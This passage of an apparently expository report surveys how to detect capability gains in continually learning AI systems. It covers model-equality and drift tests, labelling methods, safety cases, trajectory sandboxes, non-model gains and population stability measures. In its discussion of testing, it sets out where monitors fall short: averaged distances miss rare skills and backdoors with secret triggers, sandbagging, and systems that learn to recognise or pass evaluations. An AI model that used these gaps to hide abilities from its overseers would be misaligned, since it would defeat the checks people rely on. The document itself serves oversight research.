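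In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to remove their safety training, saved ten stages of each, and tested whether the toxicity of each stage's answers differed from the original model's. The test detected a change in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts even for the stages closest to the original, and it detected more distant stages after fewer prompts. When they compared a model with itself, the test gave a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

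In another experiment, Richter and colleagues tested a change that improved performance. The baseline was Llama 3 8B, a small general model, translating from English into Spanish and French. They set the tolerance at the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which raised the average score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 0.168 to 0.177. They then swapped in Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scores 0.297. The test detected the change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. A detector built only to catch a rise in errors would not have flagged it.

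The alarm doesn't show whether the translations got better or worse, because the network can bet on either higher or lower scores. But the scores are already on file, so the operator can find the direction by comparing the two averages. This works only for the behaviour that the operator chose to score. Translation has an established measure, but Richter and colleagues concede that designing a score for some safety-critical behaviours, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), is still an open problem. The replacement was also a different model that translated much better, a far larger change than one would expect from a few weeks of user feedback.

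### Comparing the text itself

An operator can test for change without choosing which behaviour to measure, by comparing the words of the two versions' answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for customers who suspect that a company selling access to a model has altered it. The customer draws several answers to each prompt from both versions and measures the similarity of every pair of answers by counting the positions where they have the same word or word fragment. The test statistic is the average similarity among the old answers, plus the average among the new ones, minus twice the average between old and new. It is close to zero if both sets of answers come from the same model.

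With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm limit of 5%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantisation.

The best evidence for this view is an experiment in which Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples, then tested it on an unrelated task, continuing paragraphs from Wikipedia. Their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples, which took 42 small updates to the weights. They had thought one might expect no effect on the Wikipedia task, and they conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text. If a model learns exploits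 through changes to its weights, those changes might likewise be detectable on unrelated prompts.

In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Prompts with coding tasks or general instructions exposed more deviations than prompts with Wikipedia paragraphs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the same test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models, warns that a pass does not certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the samples it compared.

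This test can't distinguish improvement from decline. Gao and colleagues mention that it could compare correctness instead of wording where an automatic checker exists, but the distance would still square the difference, which removes its sign. If the tested version solves a problem 40% of the time and the current one 60%, the result is 0.2², or 0.04, and it is the same if the rates are swapped. One advantage of squaring before averaging over prompts is that a gain on one prompt and a loss on another add up, whereas they would cancel in an overall error rate.

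### Buying labels to learn the direction

The sign of a change comes back if somebody pays for correct answers. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, a paper from November, score each question by which version gets it right:

- +1 if only the new version does
- −1 if only the old version does
- 0 if both do or neither does

The average of these scores, θ, is the change in accuracy. Given a tolerance δ, the update has improved the model if θ > δ, worsened it if θ < −δ, and made a negligible difference otherwise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the new version correctly answers 90 that the old one gets wrong, and the old version correctly answers 20 that the new one gets wrong. Then θ is 7 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points the result is "improved", which a one-sided test for degradation cannot return.

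Questions on which the two versions give the same final answer score 0 without a label. For the rest, a language model acting as judge predicts the score m, and a few human labels correct its mistakes, as in the risk monitor of Zhang and colleagues. Each labelled question yields the estimate

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

where μ is the judge's average prediction over all the questions, Y is the true score, and r is how often the method draws this question relative to drawing at random. If the judge expects a gain of 4 points overall and predicted 0.9 for a question whose true score is 0, and the method draws that question twice as often as chance would, Z is 0.04 − 0.45 = −0.41. One such estimate is almost worthless by itself. The method, SOLD, bets on a long series of them much as Richter and colleagues bet on scores, stops as soon as the evidence is conclusive, and keeps the chance of a wrong verdict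 below a set limit.

SOLD saves labels mainly by choosing the questions well. The usual rule is to label the questions that the judge is unsure about, but Zhou and colleagues show that this can backfire with a good judge. When the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, the usual rule seldom draws the question, so r, the probability of drawing it, is small. If the judge were wrong, dividing by r would produce a large negative estimate. The test must allow for that possibility, so it can only place small bets, and evidence builds up slowly even if the judge never errs. In one simulated case, the usual rule needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one, while SOLD needed 518 with the more accurate judge.

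The table gives the average number of labels that other methods needed for each label SOLD used. EVOUNA is a set of questions that people have graded, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test for language models.

| Method | Simulations | EVOUNA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling, no judge | 2.45 | 2.39 | 5.41 |
| DISCERN, a recent rival | 2.88 | 2.59 | 6.65 |
| Four other ways of using the judge | 1.16 to 6.49 | 1.28 to 2.75 | 1.36 to 9.47 |

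SOLD needed 58% to 82% fewer labels than random labelling without a judge, and roughly 14% to 26% fewer than the best of the other methods that use a judge. The advantage was smaller when a real improvement only just exceeded the tolerance. In the four EVOUNA cases of that kind, the other methods needed 1.02 to 1.73 times as many labels as SOLD. No method reached a wrong verdict in any run on the two real datasets.

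The MMLU-Pro experiment used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge to compare versions of Llama and Mistral that are years older. A developer whose strongest model is the one that changed has no such judge. Zhou and colleagues cite a result from Dorner and colleagues (2025) that the basic form of this correction saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They also note that a judge that shares the biases of the signal that shaped an update can overstate the update's gain.

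The average can hide a gain that matters when deciding whether to retest. If only the new version solves 80 questions and only the old version solves another 80, θ is zero and the verdict is "negligible", though the new version may have gained an important capability. Counting the +1 scores alone would not show whether it has, because a model that answers partly at random will sometimes be right where an identical copy is wrong. The operator would have to ask both versions the questions on which they differed several times.

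The choice of old version for the comparison matters just as much. Cursor can ship a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, or about 144 a month. If each one gained a tenth of a point over the last, no comparison between consecutive checkpoints would exceed a one-point tolerance, but the total gain would be more than 14 points. Each checkpoint therefore has to be compared with the tested version. Errors also accumulate over repeated tests. With a 5% chance of a wrong verdict on each update, 144 updates could produce about seven wrong verdicts a month. Zhou and colleagues point to existing statistical corrections for long series of tests, which require more evidence for each verdict.

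### Rewording, hidden skills and private memories

The text of a model's answers can change a great deal without the model becoming more dangerous. For example, training an assistant to write shorter replies will alter nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues compared their text distance with the difference in accuracy on coding problems and found that the distance accounted for only about two-fifths of the variation (R² = 0.39). In one pair with a large distance, both versions failed almost every problem, one by writing incorrect code and the other by printing nonsense. They also found that one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though it was supposed to be the same model as Meta's.

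The reply is to set the tolerance by a change that everybody accepts as harmless. Richter and colleagues used the differences made by new sampling settings (0.0038 for toxicity) and by worked examples (0.0072 for translation). This is sensible, and for a learning system it is unavoidable, since a test that detects 42 small weight updates would go off almost constantly. But a tolerance wide enough to allow ordinary learning may also allow a dangerous skill to go undetected.

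A new skill can produce only a very small change on the chosen prompts. Both distances average over the prompts, so a rare kind of task affects them as little as it affects an error rate. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, if the two versions give different final answers on fewer questions than the tolerance allows, the method returns "negligible" without collecting any labels. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

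Defenders can answer that changing a model's weights to improve one skill also affects others. The Wikipedia result supports them, and so does a finding by Richter and colleagues, who tuned copies of Llama 3 on ordinary tasks and measured how toxic the answers became. The most toxic copy, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. These side effects show that something changed, but nothing suggests that more important skills produce larger ones. A model could learn a great deal about exploits and still change so little on Wikipedia paragraphs that it stays well within the tolerance.

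This answer mostly fails for skills in storage. A coding agent's responses should be the same as before on any prompt that does not call for the saved skill file, so they would not reveal the new skill. The operator should add prompts on exploits and other dangerous subjects, but then somebody is again choosing which abilities to look for, which the view was meant to avoid.

Separate memories raise a different problem, because there may be as many systems as users. At $0.14, the most that Gao and colleagues paid for their Wikipedia audit, auditing each of a million users once would cost $140,000. At the 1% false-alarm limit they used for commercial services, the audits would also flag up to 10,000 users whose systems had not changed. Most of the true alarms would be useless too, since personal memory is meant to change the answers. An outside auditor who opens a new account may also find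 a perfect match with the tested version because the account's memory is empty, while long-standing users have something quite different.

An operator could narrow this down by auditing a random sample of accounts, or by starting with memory stores that many agents share, because a skill saved there reaches the most people. Because text files are readable, searching them for saved exploit routines may also reveal more than comparing answers. In each case the operator should run the prompts on a copy and delete it afterwards. Barez warns that a system that learns from everything it encounters also trains on its evaluations, and may learn to pass them. A fixed set of prompts that the live system sees every week would be especially easy to learn.

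### The triggers that safety cases and rulebooks name

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which claims that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because it lacks the stealth or the awareness of its own situation to do so. This argument no longer holds once a model gains the missing abilities. DeepMind expects the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers call this expectation informal and not tied to measurable criteria. They add that DeepMind will spend those months trying to improve planning and awareness of context, because customers want them, and that these are among the abilities that would undermine the case.

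Barrett and colleagues ask developers to state in advance what would force a reassessment. Their examples are an update to the model, a jump in capability that continuous evaluation detects, a change in where or how people use the system, and new intelligence about threats. They also want developers to specify which model version, setting and capability levels the case covers. But a trigger based on updates is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning, because it goes off constantly if every adjustment counts and never if only official releases do. It needs something like a drift bound to be usable. A trigger based on capability jumps works only if someone is already testing capability.

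The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its long-term memory, tools and surrounding software. Until a developer defines what it tested, nobody can say whether a thousand new entries in a memory file count as a departure from the tested version.

Official rules put more weight on releases. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, and according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its risk assessment applies to major deployment decisions, such as releasing a model or "ahead of a significant update". A system that improves through use involves no such decision, though how far the Code reaches beyond these examples depends on its detailed wording. Developers' own frameworks typically set capability thresholds, but someone has to order a test before a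 threshold can be applied. According to Barrett and colleagues' description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, DeepMind tests on a schedule and assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models it develops before the next regular test will too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and found a median of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Most frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for significant actions, which lets the company decide when to act. Most also score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so a new skill may not trigger anything if it falls outside the categories they name, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

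## The view that capability must be tested directly

An operator who compares a learning system with its tested version can detect changes only on the prompts used in the comparison. Supporters of direct testing conclude that the operator should choose those prompts based on risk. For example, to learn whether a coding assistant can write a working exploit, testers have to give it flawed software and see whether it can exploit the flaw. Such tests are harder to plan for a system that keeps learning, because each result goes out of date. Even a model that never changes can become more dangerous if people outside the company find better ways to use it.

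### What ordinary use leaves out

Traffic reveals only the skills that users ask for, so the assistant's gain in exploit skill in the earlier example barely changed its overall error rate. A test with twenty exploit tasks would reveal the gain. An assistant with a 5% success rate would solve five or more only about once in 400 tests, while one with a 60% success rate would almost always do so. If one request in ten thousand is for an exploit, the operator would need about 200,000 requests to collect twenty from traffic, and would still have to recognise them and check whether the code worked.

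Ordinary users also rarely get the best out of a system. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, with observing that models often fail when given only a question but succeed when testers add tools and supporting software, which testers call elicitation. According to the paper, a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only a testing configuration. Logs of everyday use have the same weakness, since they record what the system did for people who may not have known how to ask.

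*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that direct tests can set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A success proves that the system has the ability, while a failure may mean only that the testers did not find the right approach. If a score rises from 10% to 40% between two tests, the system may have learned something, or the testers may have written better prompts. The testers can tell which by trying the new prompts on a stored copy of the earlier version.

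### Following the path of a learning system

Ideally, evaluators would repeat these tests each time the system learned something. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is infeasible for a system that learns often and separately for each user. They propose evaluating trajectories, meaning how a system's capabilities and propensities change with experience. Before release, evaluators would identify the capabilities and propensities the system could develop and estimate how likely each outcome is. After release, monitors would forecast how each deployed copy will change.

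The mapping takes place in what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox:

1. Evaluators start many copies of the system and give each one its own long history over many sessions.
2. The inputs follow a script, or come from simulated users who react to the system's answers, or depend on the system's own choice of what to do next.
3. After each round, the copy gets feedback from a fixed rule, a simulated person or its own reflection, and learns through whatever mechanisms the product uses.
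4. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning, test the copy's capabilities and propensities, and then let it continue.

One copy of CodeBot might spend six simulated months with web designers, another with security researchers, and a third with an attacker who breaks a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. If only the second copy's exploit score rose, the developer would know before release which experience produces the gain and roughly how much of it the gain requires.

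The sandbox records then become training data for the monitors. Each example combines the system's state, the interactions that followed and the test scores after them. From many such examples, a model can learn to predict whether, say, the exploit score will pass a threshold within the next hundred sessions. It should also report how uncertain the forecast is. Such a monitor reads ordinary use, but it looks for experiences that lead to a skill, so unlike the detectors in the earlier sections, it could give a warning before any user had asked for an exploit.

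Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own. The one working precedent they cite for the monitors covers only in-context learning. In that work, Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulated in its context. Parts of the sandbox already exist for agents that learn through storage. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), researchers copied an agent's memories or skills at six checkpoints and tested each copy on tasks outside the agent's learning episodes. *SCLATE* (2026) provides software that carries an agent's state from one session to the next and traces each model call to the component that made it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures whether a system improves over a sequence of related problems. These projects were built to study how well agents learn the tasks they are given, not whether harmless work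 teaches them something dangerous.

Simulating a realistic history may be the hardest part. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on learning agents, cites the researcher Alex Mallen's point that a developer could write a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but would find it much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. The post also predicts that companies will be tempted to test without any simulated history and hope that the results carry over. It is cautiously optimistic that this will be enough for systems whose learning is limited and takes place in text.

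Even a realistic sandbox gives limited assurance for a product with many users. If evaluators run 100 typical histories and none ends badly, the true share of bad outcomes could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Among a million users whose systems learn separately, 3% would be 30,000 systems.

### When small differences grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues spend much of their paper on two reasons why the plan might fail, both from the theory of dynamical systems. One is sensitivity to small changes. In a chaotic system, a small difference δ₀ between two starting states grows roughly as

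δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. Forecasts then fail beyond a certain horizon even if the forecaster knows the rules exactly, as happens with the weather. Better measurement helps very little. If differences double every week, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 weeks. Two copies of CodeBot that differ by a single note might therefore have quite different skills by the summer.

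The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are regions of its state space that nearby paths move towards and then stay in. Sandbox testing finds only the attractors that the tested histories reach. An agent's memory could plausibly create several attractors, because stored notes influence what the agent retrieves, which in turn influences the notes it writes next. An assistant with a few early notes about exploits might keep returning to the subject, while an otherwise identical assistant without those notes might never take it up. Users can strengthen the pattern by rewarding the answers it produces.

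One pair of diverging histories can demonstrate sensitivity, and one history that settles somewhere new can demonstrate another attractor, but no number of uneventful runs rules either out. The hidden attractor seems the more serious problem for safety, because a forecaster that loses track of a chaotic system can at least report growing uncertainty, while sandbox results give no sign of a region that none of the histories entered.

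It is unknown whether real products behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues call it plausible, mainly by analogy, and believe that developers can design around it. They suggest update rules that make different histories converge, limits on how much experience a system accumulates before its forecasts become unreliable, and circuit breakers that pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. They also consider adjusting what drives the system to explore. Curiosity leads it to regions the sandbox would otherwise miss but makes it more sensitive. Preferring the familiar makes it more stable, though it may get stuck. These designs have a commercial drawback, since a system whose histories converge probably adapts less to each customer. Adopting them would be voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave regulation to future work.

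Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that output filters are not enough, because filters may miss new capabilities or catch them too late. Another objection is that developers already explore possible behaviours before release through fine-tuning and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). They agree that the aim is similar, but say that this practice ignores what each system experiences after deployment. Their weakest reply is to the suggestion that no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this may be true and ask for experiments to settle it. If it is true, sandbox tests could still reveal dangers but could not rule them out.

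### Gains that arise outside the model

Capabilities can improve without the deployed model learning anything. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three kinds of "non-model gains", their term for improvements that do not depend on a better base model.

| Kind of gain | Where the ability comes from | Example | Can developers forecast it? |
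|---|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation for each task | With a new technique, a small Qwen model performed on a par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini | This looks promising, because regular scaling laws are emerging |
| Systems gain | Tools, prompts and software built around the model | Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw | Harder to extrapolate, though experiments can measure past gains |
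| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government combines a model with undisclosed vulnerabilities | Even the starting level is hard to establish |

They expect three more sources to matter later: robot bodies, the combined effects of very many interacting AI systems, and continual learning. They mostly use "continual learning" to mean changes to a model's weights. A skill file that an assistant saves for itself is closer to what they call a systems gain, except that the assistant makes the improvement itself.

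Non-model gains weaken any assessment that a developer makes only once, before release. They cost little compared with training a new model, and successful supporting software can spread freely once people know how to build it. Goemans and colleagues cite the software that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in autumn 2025. In a case like this, the developer's drift detectors could react only to the group's requests, and comparing the model with the tested version would show no change.

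When a published technique lets people do more with a model, it is debatable whether the model has gained a capability or already had it. If capability means what a system can do when used as well as possible, the technique may only show that the earlier assessment was too low. The practical response is the same either way, because the old result no longer describes what people can do with the model.

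Goemans and colleagues want developers to replace the question "what is the model capable of" with a narrower one about what a person with given resources could get from it in a given time. Some companies have begun to do this. Stelling and colleagues quote a safety framework whose developer promises to prepare the version it tests with the tools that a particular attacker might use. They gave it 25% on this criterion, partly because it did not explain how the effect of such tools differs between kinds of model. Goemans and colleagues doubt that any developer can anticipate everything outsiders will try, so they also propose watching for new techniques after release. Developers would follow:

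- the public leaderboards of agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Cybench, which tests hacking
- new code on GitHub and new research papers
- discussions on X and Reddit
- reports from partners who monitor how customers use the models and from groups that share intelligence about threats

When a technique appears that might strengthen a dangerous ability, the developer would reassess the models already in use. This has an advantage over monitoring traffic, because leaderboards record what the best available methods achieve, not what the average user gets. A developer can also act on a published method before anyone misuses it. But secret methods don't appear on leaderboards, and a state hacking group has no reason to publish its software. Public sources such as GitHub also don't show what one company's assistant has learned from its own users, as CodeBot did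 from security researchers.

Goemans and colleagues reply to two objections. One is that the base model still limits capability, since many of the best-known system-level gains used models at or near the frontier. They answer that cheaper methods give more people access to dangerous abilities, even if the limit stays the same. This addresses how many people can cause harm, but not whether the base model limits the maximum capability. If it does set a firm limit, a thorough test of the base model before release would hold up better than they suggest.

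The other objection is that measures beyond testing the model, such as monitoring cloud computing for suspicious use, are premature or impractical. Supporters concede that some may prove unworkable, but say that waiting until current rules have failed would leave governments and companies unprepared.

### Monitoring by capability in hospitals

In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose capability-based monitoring for medicine, which sounds as though it would detect gains. They argue that the usual reason for expecting decline, a change in the patients since training, does not apply to language models because they weren't trained for a particular clinical task or group of patients. They think the models' errors are more likely to come from prompts, outdated knowledge or the way staff use them.

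Kellogg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking abilities that several tasks share, such as summarising, translating, extracting information and refusing unsafe requests. In their example, a hospital uses one model to summarise patients' stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Each task has a few cases of missing information, too few to reveal a pattern, but together they show that the model drops information when the input exceeds a certain length.

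Pooling tasks makes an increase in errors easier to detect. Suppose each of three tasks produces 500 summaries a month, and 2% normally leave something out. If the rate rises to 3%, each task has 15 faulty summaries instead of 10, and a count that high would occur by chance about one month in twelve. Together the tasks have 45 instead of 30, which would occur by chance less than one month in a hundred.

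But "capability" here does not mean what safety assessors mean by it. It refers to a family of everyday tasks, which the hospital measures mainly on the outputs its staff request, so an ability that nobody uses does not appear in the figures. The recommended responses also concern decline, including finding the cause of errors, repairing prompts and preparing to work without the model. A hospital could use the same pooled figures to test for a fall in errors, but Kellogg and colleagues do not propose this.

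Only one of their recommendations covers new abilities. They advise hospitals to make someone responsible for scanning outside sources for new model capabilities, so that monitoring can expand to include them. They expect automated measures to lag behind, so more checking must be done by hand at first. Scanning outside sources would alert a hospital to a new feature that researchers had written about, but not to a skill that the hospital's own assistant had picked up from its staff.

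### What repeated testing costs

Frequent direct testing is realistic for a narrow product. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to run standardised tests on medical devices while the devices learn. They accept that evaluators can test a system comprehensively after each learning step if it has a few well-defined tasks. A general-purpose assistant has too many tasks, and often too many versions, for this.

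Frequent direct testing is expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars on some models, and that newer tests of agents are becoming prohibitively expensive. One team spent $5,000 testing how well GPT-4 handled long texts. At that price, a company that released a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, would pay about $720,000 a month for a single benchmark. Sandbox testing is also expensive. Testing with 100 simulated users every two weeks over six months of history would take 1,300 rounds, and evaluators would have to repeat much of this whenever the developer changed how the system learns.

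The usual compromise is to test at intervals. If a company tests once a month, a new skill goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The company can shorten that time by running a small set of high-risk tasks often and the full assessment rarely. Twenty exploit tasks are enough to catch a jump in success rate from 5% to 60%, but not a rise from 5% to 10%.

For outside evaluators, access is a harder problem than cost. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose three standard levels of access, from sending prompts with minimal information up to full access to the model's internals. Barez argues that auditors of a system that keeps learning would need continuing access to its training data, current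 weights and update process, rather than a single audit before release.

### How tests lose their value

Tests can also change the system they measure because, as Barez warns, a learning system trains on its own evaluations. Testers can prevent this by stopping the system from learning during the test. In *EvoDisco* (2026), the agent can read its memory during the final evaluation but cannot add to it. The sandboxes of Pacchiardi and colleagues suspend learning in the same way. This is easy for a developer with a private copy, but an outside tester who uses the public product may be unable to switch learning off. If several agents share a memory, one test could influence all of them.

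Freezing the system does not stop people from learning about the test. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that measurements of AI are not independent of the industry they measure, because developers and their models learn what evaluators look for. A good score may then reflect preparation. For dangerous abilities, a misleadingly low score is the bigger worry, as with the CodeBot that learns to recognise evaluations. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that a system that chooses its own experiences might explore differently once it recognises a sandbox.

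Publishing a test can also speed up the gain it was meant to detect. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same series on learning agents, points out that researchers can use an evaluation of an important ability as a target for improving their systems. Keeping the test secret would prevent this, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking whether it works.

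A test that a system has mastered cannot register further gains. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes this as part of a test suite's normal life cycle. Developers begin with hard tasks that the system passes in fewer than one in ten attempts, and use them to measure progress. Once the system passes nearly all of them, they keep the tasks to catch regressions. The suite then works like a one-sided drift detector, which detects declines but not gains. To keep detecting gains, developers have to keep writing harder tasks.

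### Who decides what to test

The most serious objection to direct testing, as to the mirrored test and fixed prompts, is that somebody has to guess which abilities matter. Sandboxes do not remove the need to guess, because at each checkpoint evaluators can run only the tests they have.

One reply is that the list of abilities to test can be short. An evaluator needs to anticipate only the abilities that could cause severe harm, and specialists in computer security and biology already have a good idea of what those are. This argument is strong for known dangers but weaker for an ability that becomes dangerous in combination with others, or one that nobody yet regards as a threat.

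Broader tasks reduce the need to guess which capabilities to test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overestimate ability when an agent does well without having the underlying skill, and underestimate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason. It proposes supplementing benchmarks with long, complex, real-world tasks. Such tasks draw on many skills at once, so an assistant that completes one may show a skill that the evaluators had not thought to test. But these evaluations are hard to standardise, so results from different months are hard to compare.

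Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend reporting channels like those for side effects of medicines, where doctors and patients can describe reactions that no trial had looked for. Users of an AI system could report abilities that surprised them. This requires no list of dangers, but someone must have already used the ability and be willing to report it.

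## Whether a capability gain shows in the inputs

Looking for capability gains in the requests people send to a system would take much less work than testing the system directly. But learning changes a system's answers, and the requests change only if users start asking for different things. Whether a gain shows in the inputs therefore depends on how users react to the improvement and how detectors compare requests.

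### The population stability index

The best-known measure of change in the inputs comes from credit scoring, where a bank must wait a long time to learn whether its predictions were right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next twelve months. The bank can't count the defaults until the year is over, but it can check sooner whether its current customers still resemble the people whose records it used to build the model.

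The population stability index (PSI) puts a number on that resemblance. The bank sorts people into bins, for example by income, and compares the share in each bin now, *a*, with the share when it built the model, *e*:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

The sum over all the bins is zero when every share is unchanged. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index to a 1994 work by Lewis, who named it and popularised its thresholds. Below 0.1 the bank does nothing, between 0.1 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. Potgieter and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, adds that people apply them without reference to how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

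Swapping the two samples leaves the index unchanged, because each bin's term becomes (e − a) · ln(e / a), where both factors have changed sign and their product is the same. An operator can see from the bins which shares rose and which fell, but can't tell from them whether the system got better or worse, because the formula doesn't use the system's answers.

Suppose a coding assistant's operator sorts requests into two bins, security questions and everything else, and security questions rise from 1% to 3% of traffic. The security bin contributes 0.02 × ln 3, or 0.0220, to the index. The other bin falls from 99% to 97% and contributes −0.02 × ln(0.97/0.99), or 0.0004. The index is therefore about 0.022, less than a quarter of the lowest threshold, although the share of security questions has tripled.

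| Security questions, up from 1% of traffic | PSI | Customary reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.022 | No action |
| 6.3% | 0.10 | Investigate |
| 11% | 0.25 | Consider rebuilding the model |

The index is even less sensitive to rarer requests. In the earlier example, one request in ten thousand asked for a working exploit. If such requests became ten times as common, the index would be about 0.002. They would have to become about 190 times as common for the index to exceed 0.1.

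### How sample size changes the reading

The fixed thresholds behave differently in small and large samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings and counted how often the index reached 0.25. With ten bins and only 50 people, it reached 0.25 in 24% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. With 500 people, it never reached 0.25 when nothing had changed, and almost never when the population had changed enough to give a true index of 0.1.

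Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, found the same sensitivity to small samples when he simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data, with an alarm threshold of 0.2. Although the data did not drift, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300 or more. Chance explains much of this. When nothing has changed, the sample size times the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, so with ten bins and 50 cases the index averages about 0.18 from noise alone.

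An assistant with millions of users has no such noise, so its operator would measure the 0.022 very precisely and, under the usual rule, ignore it. A test that accounts for sample size would do better. With two bins and 1,000 requests, the sample size times the index is about 22, and chance alone would push that product above 3.84 only one time in twenty. But in a sample of a million, the same test would also flag a rise from 1% to 1.03%.

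To avoid both problems, Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic that raises an alarm only when the share of some category has moved by more than a user-set tolerance. The tolerance can't exceed the smallest share in the reference data, which is 1% in the example. A rise from 1% to 3% is a change of two percentage points, so the statistic would detect it given a large enough sample. The weakness of the customary index can therefore be fixed, as long as the cause is a change in traffic.

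### When the system learns and the traffic stays the same

If the assistant becomes good at exploits while users keep sending the same mix of requests, every *a* equals its *e* and the PSI is zero, so a better threshold won't help detect the gain.

A detector that uses only the inputs can't detect a capability gain that leaves the input distribution unchanged. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives a proof that data drift if and only if they depend statistically on time. Input drift therefore means that someone could guess the date of a request from its content better than chance. If requests have the same distribution in June as in January, nobody can do this, whatever the assistant has learned in between. A detector that compares only the requests will then raise alarms at its false-alarm rate, just as it would with a frozen system.

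One partial exception is a system that learns by saving notes, which it reads along with the user's request. If the detector compares everything the model reads, a growing memory file will show up as drift, which gives some warning that the system has changed. But the detector would treat a note about a user's preferred date format and a note on how to exploit a web server alike, and harmless notes are likely to be far more common.

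### Embedding drift

Sorting requests into bins requires someone to choose the bins. For text, an operator can instead use an encoder, a neural network that turns each request into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The operator encodes a reference batch and a recent batch with the same encoder, then tests whether the two sets of vectors could come from the same distribution.

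*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a common test for this. Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024), in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, describe it as a distance between the averages of two samples after a mathematical function called a kernel has mapped them into another space. In practice, the kernel *k* scores how similar two vectors are, and the squared distance is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

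where x and x′ are reference requests and y and y′ are recent ones. If requests in each batch have an average similarity of 0.60 to others in the same batch, and of 0.57 to those in the other batch, the result is 0.06. Gao and colleagues used this calculation to compare the answers of two versions of a model. To find out whether 0.06 is more than chance, the operator shuffles the two batches together, splits them at random many times, and checks how often the random splits give a value as large.

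Embeddings reflect style as well as subject. In *ASK-NN* (2026), researchers encoded texts by people and texts by GPT-4 with a fixed encoder, multilingual-e5-large, and most of the tests they tried could distinguish the two groups at moderate sample sizes. If an assistant began receiving requests from other software instead of people, its inputs might therefore show large embedding drift even if the tasks were the same.

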